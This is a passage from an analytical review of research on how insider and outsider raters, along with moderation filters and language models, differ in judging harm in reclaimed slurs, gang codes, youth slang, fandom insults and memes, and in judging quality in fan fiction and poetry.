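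Stereotypes about the group a post discusses can also change its label. For *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) had 857 untrained American raters judge 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each of eight groups, including Muslims, women, communists and liberals. The raters also scored a typical member of each group for friendliness, helpfulness, peacefulness and intelligence. Each additional point for intelligence, on an eight-point scale, was associated with 3% more hate labels on posts about that group and about 25% lower odds of disagreeing with other raters. The average of the other three traits had no significant effect.

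Three percent is a small difference, and the researchers had chosen posts that divided an earlier set of raters. But the result shows that raters can share a tendency unrelated to slang. These raters were more alert to attacks on groups they thought of as capable, which would produce amplified harm for some groups and missed harm for others.

### Reclaimed slurs and the missing author

A rater who sees a reclaimed slur often has to guess who wrote the post. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, tried to measure how much the author's identity matters. To build their dataset, QueerReclaimLex, they collected tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and kept ones that used slurs without malice but that the filter Detoxify scored as highly toxic. They turned 109 of these into templates with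 the slur left blank, then filled each blank with different slurs from a list of eight, from "queer", which is widely reclaimed, to much more contested words.

The team recruited six gender-queer raters through the organisation Queer in AI and assigned two to each post. The raters labelled each post twice, once assuming that its author belonged to the group the slur names and once assuming that the author did not. They judged 15.5% of posts harmful when they assumed an insider had written them and 82.4% when they assumed an outsider had. Agreement between raters was higher for insider authors (Cohen's kappa of 0.80) than for outsider authors (0.60).

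Part of that gap comes from the instructions. Raters received a definition of harm with eleven criteria, nine of which apply only when the author is an outsider, including using a slur pejoratively and attacking a minority. Raters who followed it had to be more lenient towards insiders. The differences within each condition are more informative. Raters were more likely to label an insider's post harmful when it applied the slur to someone else, and never did when the author was recalling someone's use of it. They were more lenient towards outsiders' posts that quoted a slur, discussed it or objected to it. Raters were evidently judging how the author was using the word, and the author's identity was one clue.

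Dorn and colleagues also tested Detoxify, Perspective and three language models on the same posts. GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the insider posts that raters called harmful, but the raters judged only 18% of the posts it flagged to be harmful. Telling the model that the author was an insider and giving it four worked examples with reasons raised that share to 31%. The same additions raised Llama 2's share to 40%, the best result in the study. These models are all old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

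The models scored even worse on 464 posts whose wording made it clear that an insider had written them, such as "some of us". Only 5% of the posts GPT-3.5 flagged there were harmful. This low share does not establish Dorn and colleagues' conclusion that models ignore such clues, because when a set contains very few harmful posts, most flags will be wrong even if the filter becomes more careful. The published figures fit a total of only about 15 harmful posts among the 464. They imply that GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about 60% of the benign posts in this set, compared with at least 80% of the benign insider posts overall. The lower rate is still very bad, but it suggests that the clues helped a little.

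No outsiders rated QueerReclaimLex, so it can't show how often they would have amplified the harm. *IYKYK* (April 2026) also had no outsider raters, but it casts doubt on the idea that insiders will agree with one another. Each of its 21 raters judged 100 posts containing one slur that their own community has partly reclaimed. Six judged posts with the n-word, six the f-word (an anti-gay slur) and nine the b-word. For each post, they said whether they would want a moderation model to report it as hate speech, first if an insider had written it and then if an outsider had.

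The table gives the raters' agreement on that question (Krippendorff's alpha) and the average gap between Perspective's score and the share of raters who wanted the post reported.

| Slur | Alpha, insider author | Alpha, outsider author | Perspective gap, insider author | Perspective gap, outsider author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-word | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| N-word | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
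| B-word | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective's scores for posts with the n-word were much closer to the scores Black raters wanted when the writer was an outsider than when the writer was an insider. No post with the word scored below 0.40. Insiders' posts with the b-word, which now appears in restaurant names and on lip balm, got no such penalty.

Agreement was poor throughout. The negative alpha for the n-word may be misleading, because alpha can drop to around zero when nearly everyone gives the same answer, but this is less likely to explain the other values. Agreement was low partly because insiders disagree about the words themselves. One trans interviewee did not feel entitled to reclaim the f-word because they thought it belonged to cisgender gay men. Raters also disagreed about what some posts meant. Two raters, both insiders with respect to the slur, interpreted a joke about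 women wanting "a lemonade moment" differently. One took it as a reference to Beyoncé, whose 2016 album is called *Lemonade*, and the other thought it was nonsense.

Agreement in QueerReclaimLex was much higher, perhaps because its raters worked from a written definition of harm. *IYKYK* deliberately gave its raters no training and recruited them through groups for people working in AI. It does not claim that its results generalise. Even so, the majority vote of three insiders on a reclaimed slur may depend heavily on which three are chosen.

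### Insiders and outsiders on the same posts

To measure amplified harm directly, insiders and outsiders have to judge the same items. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), who coined the terms "amplified harm" and "missed harm", did this on a large scale in *ModelCitizens*. They took 2,520 statements from Toxigen, a collection of machine-written remarks about minorities, had GPT-4o write a hostile and a friendly Reddit thread around each one, and dropped the threads that insiders found unrealistic. That left 4,302 versions with context, which together with the original statements made 6,822 posts.

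The posts concern eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Three members of the group and three non-members rated each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic, offensive or harmful it was to that group. A score above 3 counted as toxic. 828 people living in the United States took part.

The insider and outsider labels differed on 27.5% of posts. Amplified harm was clearly more common than missed harm for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people, Jewish people and Black people. The two were closer to equal for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. For posts about Asians, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian raters reported. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become especially sensitive about some groups and overestimate harm to them. That would fit the task, which asked outsiders to guess how a remark affects other people, because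 someone who is unsure may well choose the higher number to be safe.

Adding a thread reduced disagreement between outsiders and insiders on posts about Asian and Black people but increased it on posts about the other six groups, mostly because outsiders missed more harm. Context therefore does not always bring outsiders closer to insiders.

The 27.5% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because raters often disagreed whichever group they belonged to. Alpha ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women. With agreement this low, two panels of three will often reach different verdicts by chance. Suppose a developer draws both panels from a single pool with no insiders or outsiders, and the average rater calls 40% of posts toxic, the share of toxic posts in the dataset. Under a standard model of how opinion varies from post to post, the two panels would differ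 on roughly 18% to 26% of posts across that range of alpha.

Most of the 27.5% could therefore be ordinary disagreement. The better evidence of systematic error is that the disagreements lean in one direction for several groups, whereas chance would produce about as much missed harm as amplified harm. Suvarna and colleagues also found statistically significant differences between insiders' and outsiders' ratings, with the largest gaps for posts about Asian people, Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women.

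A second limit is that a machine wrote all the statements. They are about minorities, and none is a real remark from one member of a community to another. They contain few of the in-jokes, dialect features or reclaimed slurs that an outsider might misread. Outsiders who overrated the harm in "All asians love kung fu movies" would not be doing so because they didn't know the vocabulary. *ModelCitizens* is thus good evidence that belonging to a group affects harm labels, but it provides little evidence about whether knowledge is the reason.

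Suvarna and colleagues tested two filters, Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool, which matched the insiders' labels on 58.6% and 63.6% of posts respectively. Both filters erred mainly by letting toxic posts through, whereas most of the outsiders erred in the opposite direction. This is consistent with how the filters treat slurs, because a tool that reacts to offensive words will flag friends who use them and pass a polite sentence about keeping a whole people out of the country.

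The team also trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the different sets of labels and tested them on 669 posts, using insiders' labels as the reference. Whether insiders should be the reference is a separate question. The copy trained on outsider labels was right 72.3% of the time, the one trained on insider labels 75.2%, and the one trained on both 74.9%. The last two differ by about two posts. The insider copy's 2.9-point lead over the outsider copy is modest, especially since insiders also labeled the test posts.

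### From identity groups to chosen subcultures

None of these studies recruited raters for belonging to a group people choose to join, such as a fandom, a game or a forum. Khalid, Rusert and Srinivasan (2022) do propose a method in *Suum Cuique* that could be applied to internet subcultures, although they tried it only on racial and ethnic communities. They assume that communities discourage language that breaks their own rules, so a remark that sounds typical of a community is unlikely to offend its members. They collected comments from Reddit forums for five communities and trained a classifier for each to estimate whether a comment came from that community. If a comment labeled offensive in a hate-speech dataset scores above 0.85, its label is worth rechecking.

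Many labels failed this check. In one dataset, 32.6% of the posts labelled as hateful sounded typical of the African American forums, and in another, 25.4% sounded typical of the South Asian ones. Khalid and colleagues then showed some of these posts to two African American and two South Asian Reddit users. Both South Asian users rejected the label on 19 of 23 tweets from a human-labelled dataset. They also both rejected 60 of 78 flags by automatic filters, including one on a complaint about food by someone who doesn't "fuck with Biryani". Both African American users rejected only 27 of 80 filter flags, and both accepted 31. Because there were only two judges per community and the posts were chosen to favour the hypothesis, these results illustrate the problem more than they test the hypothesis.

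The method has a serious weakness when a community tolerates abuse. On a forum where members routinely insult women, the classifier would treat those insults as typical and flag every correct label for review. The risk may be greater for subcultures that people choose to join, because people can join one in order to say things that others forbid.

Khalid and colleagues mention Reddit's r/wallstreetbets, a forum for risky stock trading, where members call themselves "autistic" without meaning to insult anyone there. A rater who doesn't know the forum could mistake this for bullying. But unlike gay men who use an anti-gay slur among themselves, the traders generally aren't the people the word describes and can hurt. A trader can explain the joke but has no special authority on whether it demeans autistic people, so a developer who wants to get both the meaning and the harm right would have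 to ask both traders and autistic people.

The direction of the errors may not be the same for hobby and fan communities either. If outsiders report too much harm to some minorities because they are anxious to protect them, they will not feel that anxiety about speedrunners or fans of a vampire series. They will still react to violent or sexual wording, so amplified harm should occur there too, but nothing in *ModelCitizens* suggests that it should be more common than missed harm.

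*Annotators with Attitudes* comes closest to testing whether knowing a subculture changes ratings, though unintentionally. Two of its five swearing posts are about fictional characters. In one, the writer hopes "that Cersei gets her ass handed to her". Someone who has watched *Game of Thrones* would recognize a viewer hoping that a villain loses, but someone who hasn't might read it as a wish for a real woman to get hurt. All 641 workers rated the post. The researchers asked them about their politics, their empathy and their views on grammar, but not whether they knew the show.

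## Missed harm: local codes, game slang, memes and fandom disputes

Missed harm is harm that insiders recognise in an item and outsiders do not. Outsiders miss it when a hand sign, a compliment or a stranger's first name looks harmless to them, whereas they usually amplify harm in response to an obvious cue, such as a slur or a swearword. Suvarna and colleagues found missed harm mainly in remarks about Asian people, but a machine wrote those remarks. Most of the studies below deal with signs that real communities use. They concern safety labels or reading comprehension, not preference labels.

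Developers are also less likely to notice missed harm than false alarms. Someone whose joke is marked as abuse may complain, and the label may then be checked, but nobody has a reason to reopen a threat marked as benign when thousands of other items have the same label.

### Codes from Chicago neighbourhoods

*Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (Frey, Patton and colleagues, 2018) describes a project at Columbia University on tweets by young people in Chicago neighbourhoods with high rates of violence. The researchers wanted software to detect aggression and grief so that outreach workers could step in before anyone got hurt. They hired two young men who had left gangs to explain what the tweets meant.

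The two men explained that an emoji of clapping hands can refer to a shooting, because "clap" is slang for shooting someone. They also decoded a post whose author was "Jay Smokin", meaning that the author was smoking marijuana and had named it after Jay, a rival gang member whom the author had allegedly killed. An outsider would probably label the post as drug use. A slang dictionary would not help, because understanding the insult requires knowing about Jay's death.

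Local knowledge also prevented false alarms. One tweet seemed to deny involvement in a killing, but the experts recognised it as lyrics by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk.

Outsiders can learn some of these codes. A social-work student who had read the experts' notes on "clap" worked out the meaning of a tweet that the experts had never seen. The tweet warned that anyone could get shot and that nobody should be caught "lacking", meaning unarmed. But names and feuds change constantly, so the team had to keep going back to the experts.

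Frey and colleagues found the explanations harder to get than they expected. The two men didn't think of their knowledge as expertise, and at first they left out vital details because they assumed everyone knew them. They learned what others missed when the team had them label tweets alongside people who did not know the area. This is a problem for the method of explaining an item and asking the rater again, because an insider may label an item correctly without realising that it needs explaining.

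There were only two experts, and they sometimes contradicted each other. Their examples show how outsiders can miss harm, but not how often this happens.

### Two experts and two students

In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, a later paper from the same project, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019) measured the gap by having four people label 1,851 tweets with images, posted by 173 users. The two experts were a Black man in his early twenties from the community and a Black woman in her late twenties who worked for a local violence-prevention organisation. The other two raters were women studying for a master's in social work, one Black and one white.

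The students had far more preparation than a typical crowdworker. They learned about the area's geography and gang rivalries, spent a week observing 20 of the users, and received feedback on 100 practice tweets. All four raters then marked whether each tweet showed aggression, loss or substance use.

| Rater | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 2.9% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
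| Student 2 | 4.8% | 15.3% | 17.2% |
| Expert 1 | 13.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| Expert 2 | 20.3% | 11.8% | 12.3% |

The experts and students differed most on aggression. Going by the published rates, both experts marked the same 190 or so tweets as aggressive, while both students agreed on only about 20. The students disagreed on 5.7% of tweets and the experts on 13.4%, so a developer who checked only raw agreement would have trusted the students more. But most of the students' agreement was on tweets that neither marked as aggressive. The correlation between their aggression labels was 0.23, compared with 0.54 for the experts.

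Hand gestures account for much of the gap. The experts as a pair disagreed with the students about aggression on 19.0% of all tweets, but on 42.3% of the 572 tweets that showed a gesture. In about 95% of all the disagreements over aggression, the experts saw it and the students did not. A gesture in the picture did not make either student significantly more likely to mark a tweet as aggressive. In interviews, the experts explained that "throwing up" a gang's sign shows allegiance to it and "throwing down" the sign shows contempt. Patton and colleagues note that adding more non-experts would probably not have revealed this. They also found that a simple model could predict many of the disagreements, which is useful for routing.

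The experts recognised places and people too. One identified a handmade card as the kind prisoners send, so labelled the tweet as loss. Both recognised several faces in a drawing as local rappers who had been killed.

For substance use, the errors went in the opposite direction. Of the 185 tweets that showed a joint, the two pairs disagreed on about a quarter, and in roughly 95% of those cases the students saw substance use and the experts did not. The students presumably knew what a joint was but seem to have thought that showing one made a tweet about drugs, which is closer to a difference in standards than a misreading. They did misread some words, including "asl", which the users wrote to mean "as hell".

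Different standards may also explain part of the aggression gap. Patton and colleagues suggest that the experts marked more tweets as aggressive because a missed threat could get someone they knew killed. For the students, a missed threat was a minor inconvenience, and they may have hesitated to call young Black people aggressive for fear of repeating a stereotype. The team also deliberately let the experts define aggression themselves, so the two pairs may have used different definitions.

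Caution alone doesn't explain the students' labels for the gestures very well. If the students had known what the signs meant, they should have marked some of them even under a strict standard, but the gestures barely affected their labels. Nobody explained the gestures to the students and asked them to label the tweets again, so how much of the gap comes from knowledge is unknown. The experts' labels were also an imperfect reference. The experts disagreed with each other on about 29% of the tweets with gestures and admitted that they had sometimes selected the wrong label by accident.

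### "Let him cook"

Young people's slang poses a different problem, because hostile expressions often have a friendly meaning too. Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha’s Digital Language*, tested how well different groups understood 100 expressions used by Generation Alpha. Mehta was a middle school student and a member of that generation.

"Let him cook" usually means "give him room to show what he can do". In one example, players are watching a streamer who is very good at building. One says "let him cook", and another predicts that the streamer will win the tournament. In a second example, a player scoffs that someone "thinks he can 1v1 me", meaning beat the player in a duel. A friend replies "Let him cook lmaoo". The first player predicts an "L", or loss, and a row of skull emojis follows, which here means that people are dying of laughter.

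A rater who has never seen the phrase may think it is about cooking and mark both conversations as benign. One who searches the web for the phrase alone will find the friendly meaning and mark both as benign with more confidence, which could make the mistake harder to catch. To see that the second conversation is mocking, the rater has to understand the skulls and the "L" and notice that everyone expects the challenger to fail.

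A rater who recognises the mockery still has to judge whether it is harmful. Taunting an opponent is normal in competitive games, so a rater who understands every word may reasonably let it pass. The harm is clearer when people mockingly use "You ate that up", which normally praises someone for doing something very well. For example, a user posts a selfie, someone replies "You ate that up ig" ("ig" is short for "I guess") with a skull emoji, another person joins in, and the user deletes the picture.

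Mehta and Giunchiglia scored each group on the basic meaning of the expressions, on how the meaning changes with context, and on recognising possible harm:

| Group | Number of people | Basic meaning | Context | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 11 to 14 | 24 | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Professional moderators | 12 | 72% | 45% | 38% |
| Parents | 18 | 68% | 42% | 35% |

The adults' scores fell sharply from the first test to the last. Most could give the gist of an expression, but few could tell how someone might use it to hurt a person. Even the moderators, who had experience with platforms for young people, did only slightly better than the parents.

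The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Twelve moderators are too few to represent the profession, and the groups did different tasks: young people explained expressions from screenshots in their own words, parents filled in an online questionnaire, and moderators worked through standardised cases. Young people also validated the answers that the study treated as correct. Those answers reflected their own usage, so they would naturally score well whether or not the answers were right about harm.

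Parts of the key look doubtful. For example, it says "kys" originally meant "know your self", from the wellness culture of the 2000s. The paper also divides 100 expressions into groups of 34.8%, 21.8% and 43.4%, which is odd because those percentages don't give whole numbers of expressions.

The test also doesn't show how well these young people would do as safety raters. They were asked what harm an expression could cause, and almost any expression can be sarcastic. Someone who suspected harm everywhere could therefore do well on the test but very badly at labelling real conversations, most of which are friendly. The 92% result shows that the young people knew the hostile uses, which a rater needs to know, but the study doesn't report how often they would have flagged innocent uses.

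GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 scored between 32.5% and 42.3% on recognising harm, about the same as the adults. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores don't measure how well current models recognise harm.

### Insults in a romance-game fandom

The most direct evidence on a fandom comes from otome games, in which the player is usually a heroine who romances male characters. In *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 620,045 posts about otome and other games from Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo. Two of the researchers, who had each played otome games for more than six years, labelled 4,308 of the posts as toxic or not, with good agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.84).

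Many of the insults were hard to recognise without knowing the fandom or its spelling habits. Players called the developer Paper Games "Dog-Paper Games" to suggest that it was greedy. Weibo users wrote "spicy chicken", which sounds like the Chinese word for garbage. On Weibo, 39.9% of the distinct toxic expressions that a model identified used slang, abbreviations, substituted characters or emojis, compared with 22.8% on Reddit. The true shares may be higher, because the researchers could count only expressions in posts that the model had caught.

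General-purpose filters missed many of the posts that the two players had labelled toxic. On Weibo, Perspective caught 58% of them, a Chinese filter called COLD caught 20%, and OpenAI's moderation tool caught 12%. On Reddit, Perspective caught 39% and OpenAI's tool caught 6%. Zhang and colleagues then gave language models a definition of toxicity and five examples, and asked them to give a short reason for each label. DeepSeek-V3 caught 80% of the toxic Weibo posts, and GPT-4o mini caught 78% of those on Reddit.

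Some of the filters' misses may come from a stricter standard for flagging posts rather than a failure to recognize slang. With the same kind of prompt, GPT-4o caught only 10% of the toxic posts on Reddit, though it can probably recognize about as much slang as the smaller GPT-4o mini. When GPT-4o did flag a post, it was right 90% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o mini, so it was probably applying a stricter standard.

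The best models still missed coded spellings, sarcasm and the fandom's own insults, such as a Reddit remark about "manwhores in this route" (a route is the storyline for one love interest). In another supposed miss, a Weibo user complains of being called "Manchild's wife" for sharing a screenshot. Under the study's own rules, reporting a slur to object to it isn't toxic, so the model may have been right not to flag the post. But the researchers rewrote their examples to protect users, so the original may have been nastier.

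Much of the labelling also depended on the standard of harm in those rules. A banner is a limited-time offer of characters or cards. "This banner is garbage" counted as criticism, but "the people who made this banner are garbage" counted as toxic. Insults to fictional characters also counted as toxic and made up 36.5% of the toxic posts in the general otome forum on Reddit. A rater from outside the fandom might understand such a post and still mark it as benign because it insults no real person. Zhang and colleagues argue that players can be so attached to a character that they take the abuse personally. That is a reason to choose a broader standard of harm, but a rater who applies a narrower one hasn't misread the post.

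Outsiders are most likely to misunderstand disputes between factions. In December 2024, a luxury brand invited the characters of one game to a promotional event and published red-carpet photos of them. Players attacked the developer for marketing the characters like pop idols, then fought one another over whether a player is a character's romantic partner or a fan. In that argument, "enjoy your idol" could be a sneer. An outsider who didn't know what the two sides believed would probably read it as friendly, even with the rest of the thread on the screen.

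In a sample of toxic Weibo posts, 55.4% attacked a faction or used language that marked membership of one, compared with 9.8% on Reddit. So the need for inside knowledge can vary widely between two communities that play the same games. But the study had no human raters from outside the fandom, so it doesn't measure how many of these posts outsiders would have missed.

### Looking words up in a knowledge graph

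A developer without insiders might try to catch missed references with a list of terms. Reyero Lobo, Daga and Alani (2022), in *Supporting Online Toxicity Detection with Knowledge Graphs*, tested this on comments from a Jigsaw dataset in which raters had tagged the groups each comment mentioned. They used a knowledge graph (a database of linked concepts) with more than 14,000 entries on gender and sexuality to search 18,948 comments that most raters had not tagged as being about either subject, and found relevant terms in 575 (3%).

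Some of these were real oversights. None of the ten raters who saw a comment about gender dysphoria, the distress that many transgender people experience, connected it to LGBT people. They tagged it as about mental illness. The list also found "Nazi pansies"; "pansy" is an old insult for gay men.

But using the list also produced errors. It matched "Most liberals are white hon" because "hon" can be a slur against transgender women, though here it is almost certainly short for "honey". Another comment contained the word "gay", and four of ten raters had tagged it as being about homosexuality, but it still counted as a miss because the study required at least half of them to agree. The 3% is therefore the share of comments worth checking, and raters had understood some of those correctly. It also covers only missing tags for the group mentioned. Reyero Lobo and colleagues did not test whether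 the same raters had missed that a comment was toxic.

### Asking insiders what outsiders will misread

Another approach is to have insiders point out which items will confuse outsiders. *MemeBridge* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well they can do this, although it tested comprehension, not harm labels. In the study, Americans submitted memes, explained them, and predicted how someone from another culture might misunderstand them. One example in the instructions was "Netflix and chill", which a newcomer might take as an invitation to watch a film rather than a sexual proposition.

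After quality checks, 621 memes remained. Sixty-three Chinese participants tried to pick the correct meaning of each meme from three options, with two people judging each one. One wrong option came from the American's prediction, and GPT-4 wrote the other. The participants chose correctly 58.8% of the time, compared with about 33% expected from guessing. They chose GPT-4's wrong answer 24.0% of the time and the American's 17.1%.

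Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that Americans are poor at predicting how Chinese people will misread their memes. That may be true, but the comparison favoured GPT-4 because the Americans had to imagine a reader from any other culture, while a prompt for GPT-4 specified a Chinese viewer. GPT-4's answers may also have been better written. The experiment does show that a single insider often guesses wrong about what outsiders will misunderstand. The Chicago experts similarly had trouble telling what was common knowledge.

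The participants also labelled each meme as positive, negative or neutral, and matched the American label 45.0% of the time. But the American labels were themselves unreliable. Four Americans labelled each meme, and on average 66.2% of them gave the most common answer, compared with about 59% if all four had picked at random. Many of the Chinese participants' apparent errors may therefore be ordinary disagreement. On a separate question about emotions, such as whether a meme was sarcastic or offensive, they were right 48.9% of the time.

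If missing cultural knowledge caused the mistakes, participants should have done worse on memes that require it. GPT-4o sorted the memes into those that needed American cultural knowledge and those that anyone could understand. Participants did worse on the first kind when labelling sentiment (43.5% against 53.0%), but slightly better when choosing the memes' meaning (59.7% against 54.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant). No Americans took the multiple-choice test, so it is unclear how many questions were simply hard. No Americans were asked to interpret Chinese memes either.

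### Deniable statements

The experts in Chicago had learned their neighbourhood's codes by living there, but people who belong to a group may not recognise coded attacks on it. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, studied this with 30 statements about immigration, religion, and gender or sexuality. Each was written to sound like a policy concern or a cultural comment, but borrowed its framing from communities that want to exclude people. The statements contained no slurs and were meant to seem harmless to readers who didn't know that kind of talk.

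The researchers recruited 104 raters, half with direct experience of the subject, such as having migrated, and half without. The two groups did not differ significantly in how harmful they found the statements, but those with experience felt the statements were more relevant to them.

Before labelling, sixty of the raters had a short conversation with a chatbot about their own experience. The chatbot turned this into a story they could reread while labelling. These raters gave an average harm rating of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for raters who skipped this stage. "Clearly harmful" labels rose from 9.5% to 17.3%. The rise was larger among people recruited for having no direct experience.

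The conversation may have reminded people of things they knew but wouldn't otherwise have used, or ten minutes of questions about a sensitive subject may have led them to think the researchers expected them to find harm. Munir and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think it less likely, because raters who had the conversation agreed with one another less, and their labels should have become more alike if they had all been trying to please the researchers. That argument is weak because few raters in the comparison group had used the top of the scale, so pushing some people towards it for any reason would spread the labels out.

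Recruiting by identity may have failed because it selected for the wrong knowledge. The statements used language borrowed from people hostile to migrants or religious minorities, and the readers most likely to recognise it are those who spend time where such people talk, which many migrants have never done. A moderator who has spent years reading extremist forums might recognise a phrase that its targets would miss, though the targets would know better what it is like to be targeted.

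## Misjudged quality: genres, jokes and fan fiction

Raters who don't know a subculture can also choose the worse of two answers, as in the *Persona 4* example. Quality here means how well an answer does what the user asked for, judged by the conventions of its genre. Repeating a line is usually a fault in a news report but not in a blues lyric, and a parody of bad poetry has to imitate its faults.

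A rater who doesn't know a genre's conventions still has to choose, and can fall back on qualities visible in any text, such as fluency, clarity and length. That works well enough for emails and recipes, but not when the genre calls for something else. The evidence comes mostly from research on creativity and AI writing, not from the preference data that developers use for training.

### Two answers to a fan-fiction request

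Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a "hurt/comfort" story about Murderbot and Dr Mensah after a mission goes wrong. Hurt/comfort is a type of fan fiction in which one character suffers and another looks after them. Murderbot, the narrator of Martha Wells's science-fiction series *The Murderbot Diaries*, is a security android that hates being touched, avoids eye contact, doesn't want to be human, and would rather watch a soap opera called *Sanctuary Moon*. Mensah is a human it trusts.

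In one answer, Mensah rushes into the medical bay and hugs Murderbot. It gazes into her eyes, weeps, and says that it finally knows how it feels to be human. The prose is graceful and the scene builds to a clear climax. In the other answer, which is half as long, Mensah sits on the far side of the room, faces the door and puts on an episode of *Sanctuary Moon*. Murderbot complains in brackets that she has picked the wrong season, but stays until the episode ends. One sentence is too long and the story stops abruptly.

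A fan will see that this character would find the embrace unbearable, and that Mensah looks away from the character out of kindness. The sarcastic brackets are also right, because the books are full of them. An outsider may see no comfort in the soap-opera answer, since two characters watch television and one of them grumbles. The fan may still mark it down for the clumsy sentence and the ending, which are faults even to someone who knows the books.

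The outsider may care about the characters as much as the fan does. Suppose both raters score two answers out of 10 for polish and for fidelity to the books, and count fidelity double. The outsider cannot judge fidelity and guesses 6 for both answers.

| Answer | Polish | Fidelity | Fan's total | Outsider's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The embrace | 8 | 3 | 14 | 20 |
| The soap opera | 5 | 9 | 23 | 17 |

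The fan prefers the soap opera by nine points, and the outsider prefers the embrace by three. The outsider would get this result with any guess that is the same for both answers, because the guesses cancel out and leave only the difference in polish. An outsider who assumes that the embrace's skilful writer must know the books would favour it even more.

Fan fiction is common in logs like WildChat, so developers who sample prompts from them will meet this problem regularly. Raters who read other fan fiction would help somewhat, because they know what to expect from the genre labels, but they wouldn't necessarily know Murderbot. For *FICSIM*, Johnson, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) built a dataset from stories on the website Archive of Our Own and their writers' tags. Nearly half of the tags referred to a particular fandom. Two of the researchers, both experts in fan studies, sorted the tags,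 but they had to check their understanding of a few with writers from other fandoms.

### Poets and students

Psychologists have long wanted to know whether students, who are cheap and plentiful, can replace experts as judges of creative work. Many measure creativity with the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Judges who know the field independently rate a set of works relative to one another, without a scoring guide, and the researchers average their ratings.

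Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, tested whether nonexperts could replace experts in rating poems. They gave 205 college students ten minutes each to write a "SciFaiku", a haiku about science fiction. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems. The two groups' average ratings had a correlation of only 0.22, so the students' ratings were a very poor guide to the poets' ratings.

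The students' ratings were also less consistent. For panels of ten, Cronbach's alpha was 0.80 for poets and 0.58 for students. This statistic measures how stable a panel's average rating is and, unlike Krippendorff's alpha, rises as the panel grows.

Inconsistency doesn't explain the low correlation, however. The full student panel was large enough to have a reliability of 0.94, so another hundred students would have produced nearly the same ranking. Correcting for the remaining noise in both panels would raise the correlation only to about 0.25. As a group, the students were consistently judging something different from what the poets were judging.

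The students also gave higher ratings, averaging 4.47 against the poets' 3.09. This comparison is doubtful because the highest average for a poem in the student data is 6.88, on a scale that supposedly ran from 1 to 6.

In a follow-up on short stories, the two groups agreed much more closely. Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009), in *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, had ten experienced writers and a group of students rate stories that college students had written in ten minutes, and the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.71. The story writers match the poem writers in number, sex and average age, so they were probably the same people. Kaufman, Baer and Cole had suggested beforehand that students might judge stories better because they know fiction better than poetry. The result fits that explanation, but a weak story may also be easier to spot than a weak three-line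 poem.

They also describe an earlier experiment in which novices agreed much more closely with experts after brief training. Five people with backgrounds in psychology practised on drawings experts had already rated, then judged 20 new ones. Their ratings correlated with those of five artists at 0.87 for quality and 0.90 for creativity. The experiment had no untrained group for comparison, so it's unclear how much the training contributed.

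These studies can show that novices differ from experts, but not that the novices are wrong, because the technique defines creativity as whatever experts in the field agree on. Experts in a form may also be unfamiliar with the genre. The ten poets knew poetry, but nobody checked whether they read science fiction, and a fan of the genre might have caught references that both the poets and the students missed.

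### Readers who preferred ChatGPT to T. S. Eliot

The best-known study of ordinary readers' taste in AI writing is Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (2024), but it is now mainly of historical interest because it used ChatGPT 3.5. Porter and Machery took poems by ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and had the chatbot write others in their styles. In one experiment, 1,634 people tried to tell which poems were human and were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

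In the other, 696 people rated ten of the poems, five written by humans and five by AI. The AI poems scored about one point higher for overall quality on a seven-point scale, and each scored higher than every human poem. Readers also rated them higher for rhythm, beauty and most other qualities, but not for originality.

Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems won because they were easier to understand. Readers in the first experiment who explained their guesses used phrases like "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about AI ones. One of the human poems was Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", a satire on a newspaper that no longer exists. It compares the paper's readers to a field of corn and mentions La Rochefoucauld, a 17th-century French moralist. Readers who have heard of neither will miss much of the joke, but they need no such knowledge to follow a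 plain poem about sadness.

This is a plausible account of readers falling back on clarity, but the study didn't test it by explaining the poems and asking for new ratings. It also had no panel of poetry experts and used a small sample of five poems of each kind. Davis (2024) replied in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*.

Other research suggests that readers sometimes find harder texts more appealing. *Parallelisms and deviations* compared poems with proverbs and humorous couplets, and found that readers rated the poems highest for aesthetic appeal although they were the hardest to understand. People who sit down to read a poem may expect some difficulty and enjoy it, but a paid rater with a queue of comparisons to finish may have less patience.

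Raters seem to mark texts down for visible roughness. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, people rated the quality of ten pairs of texts, each with one text by a person and one by an AI. They rated the AI text higher in three pairs, and in those the human text was informal, with typos and incomplete sentences. In six of the other seven pairs there was no difference. This suggests that raters will also mark down the soap-opera answer, with its run-on sentence, and texts in any genre whose members write casually on purpose.

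### Trained writers and general readers

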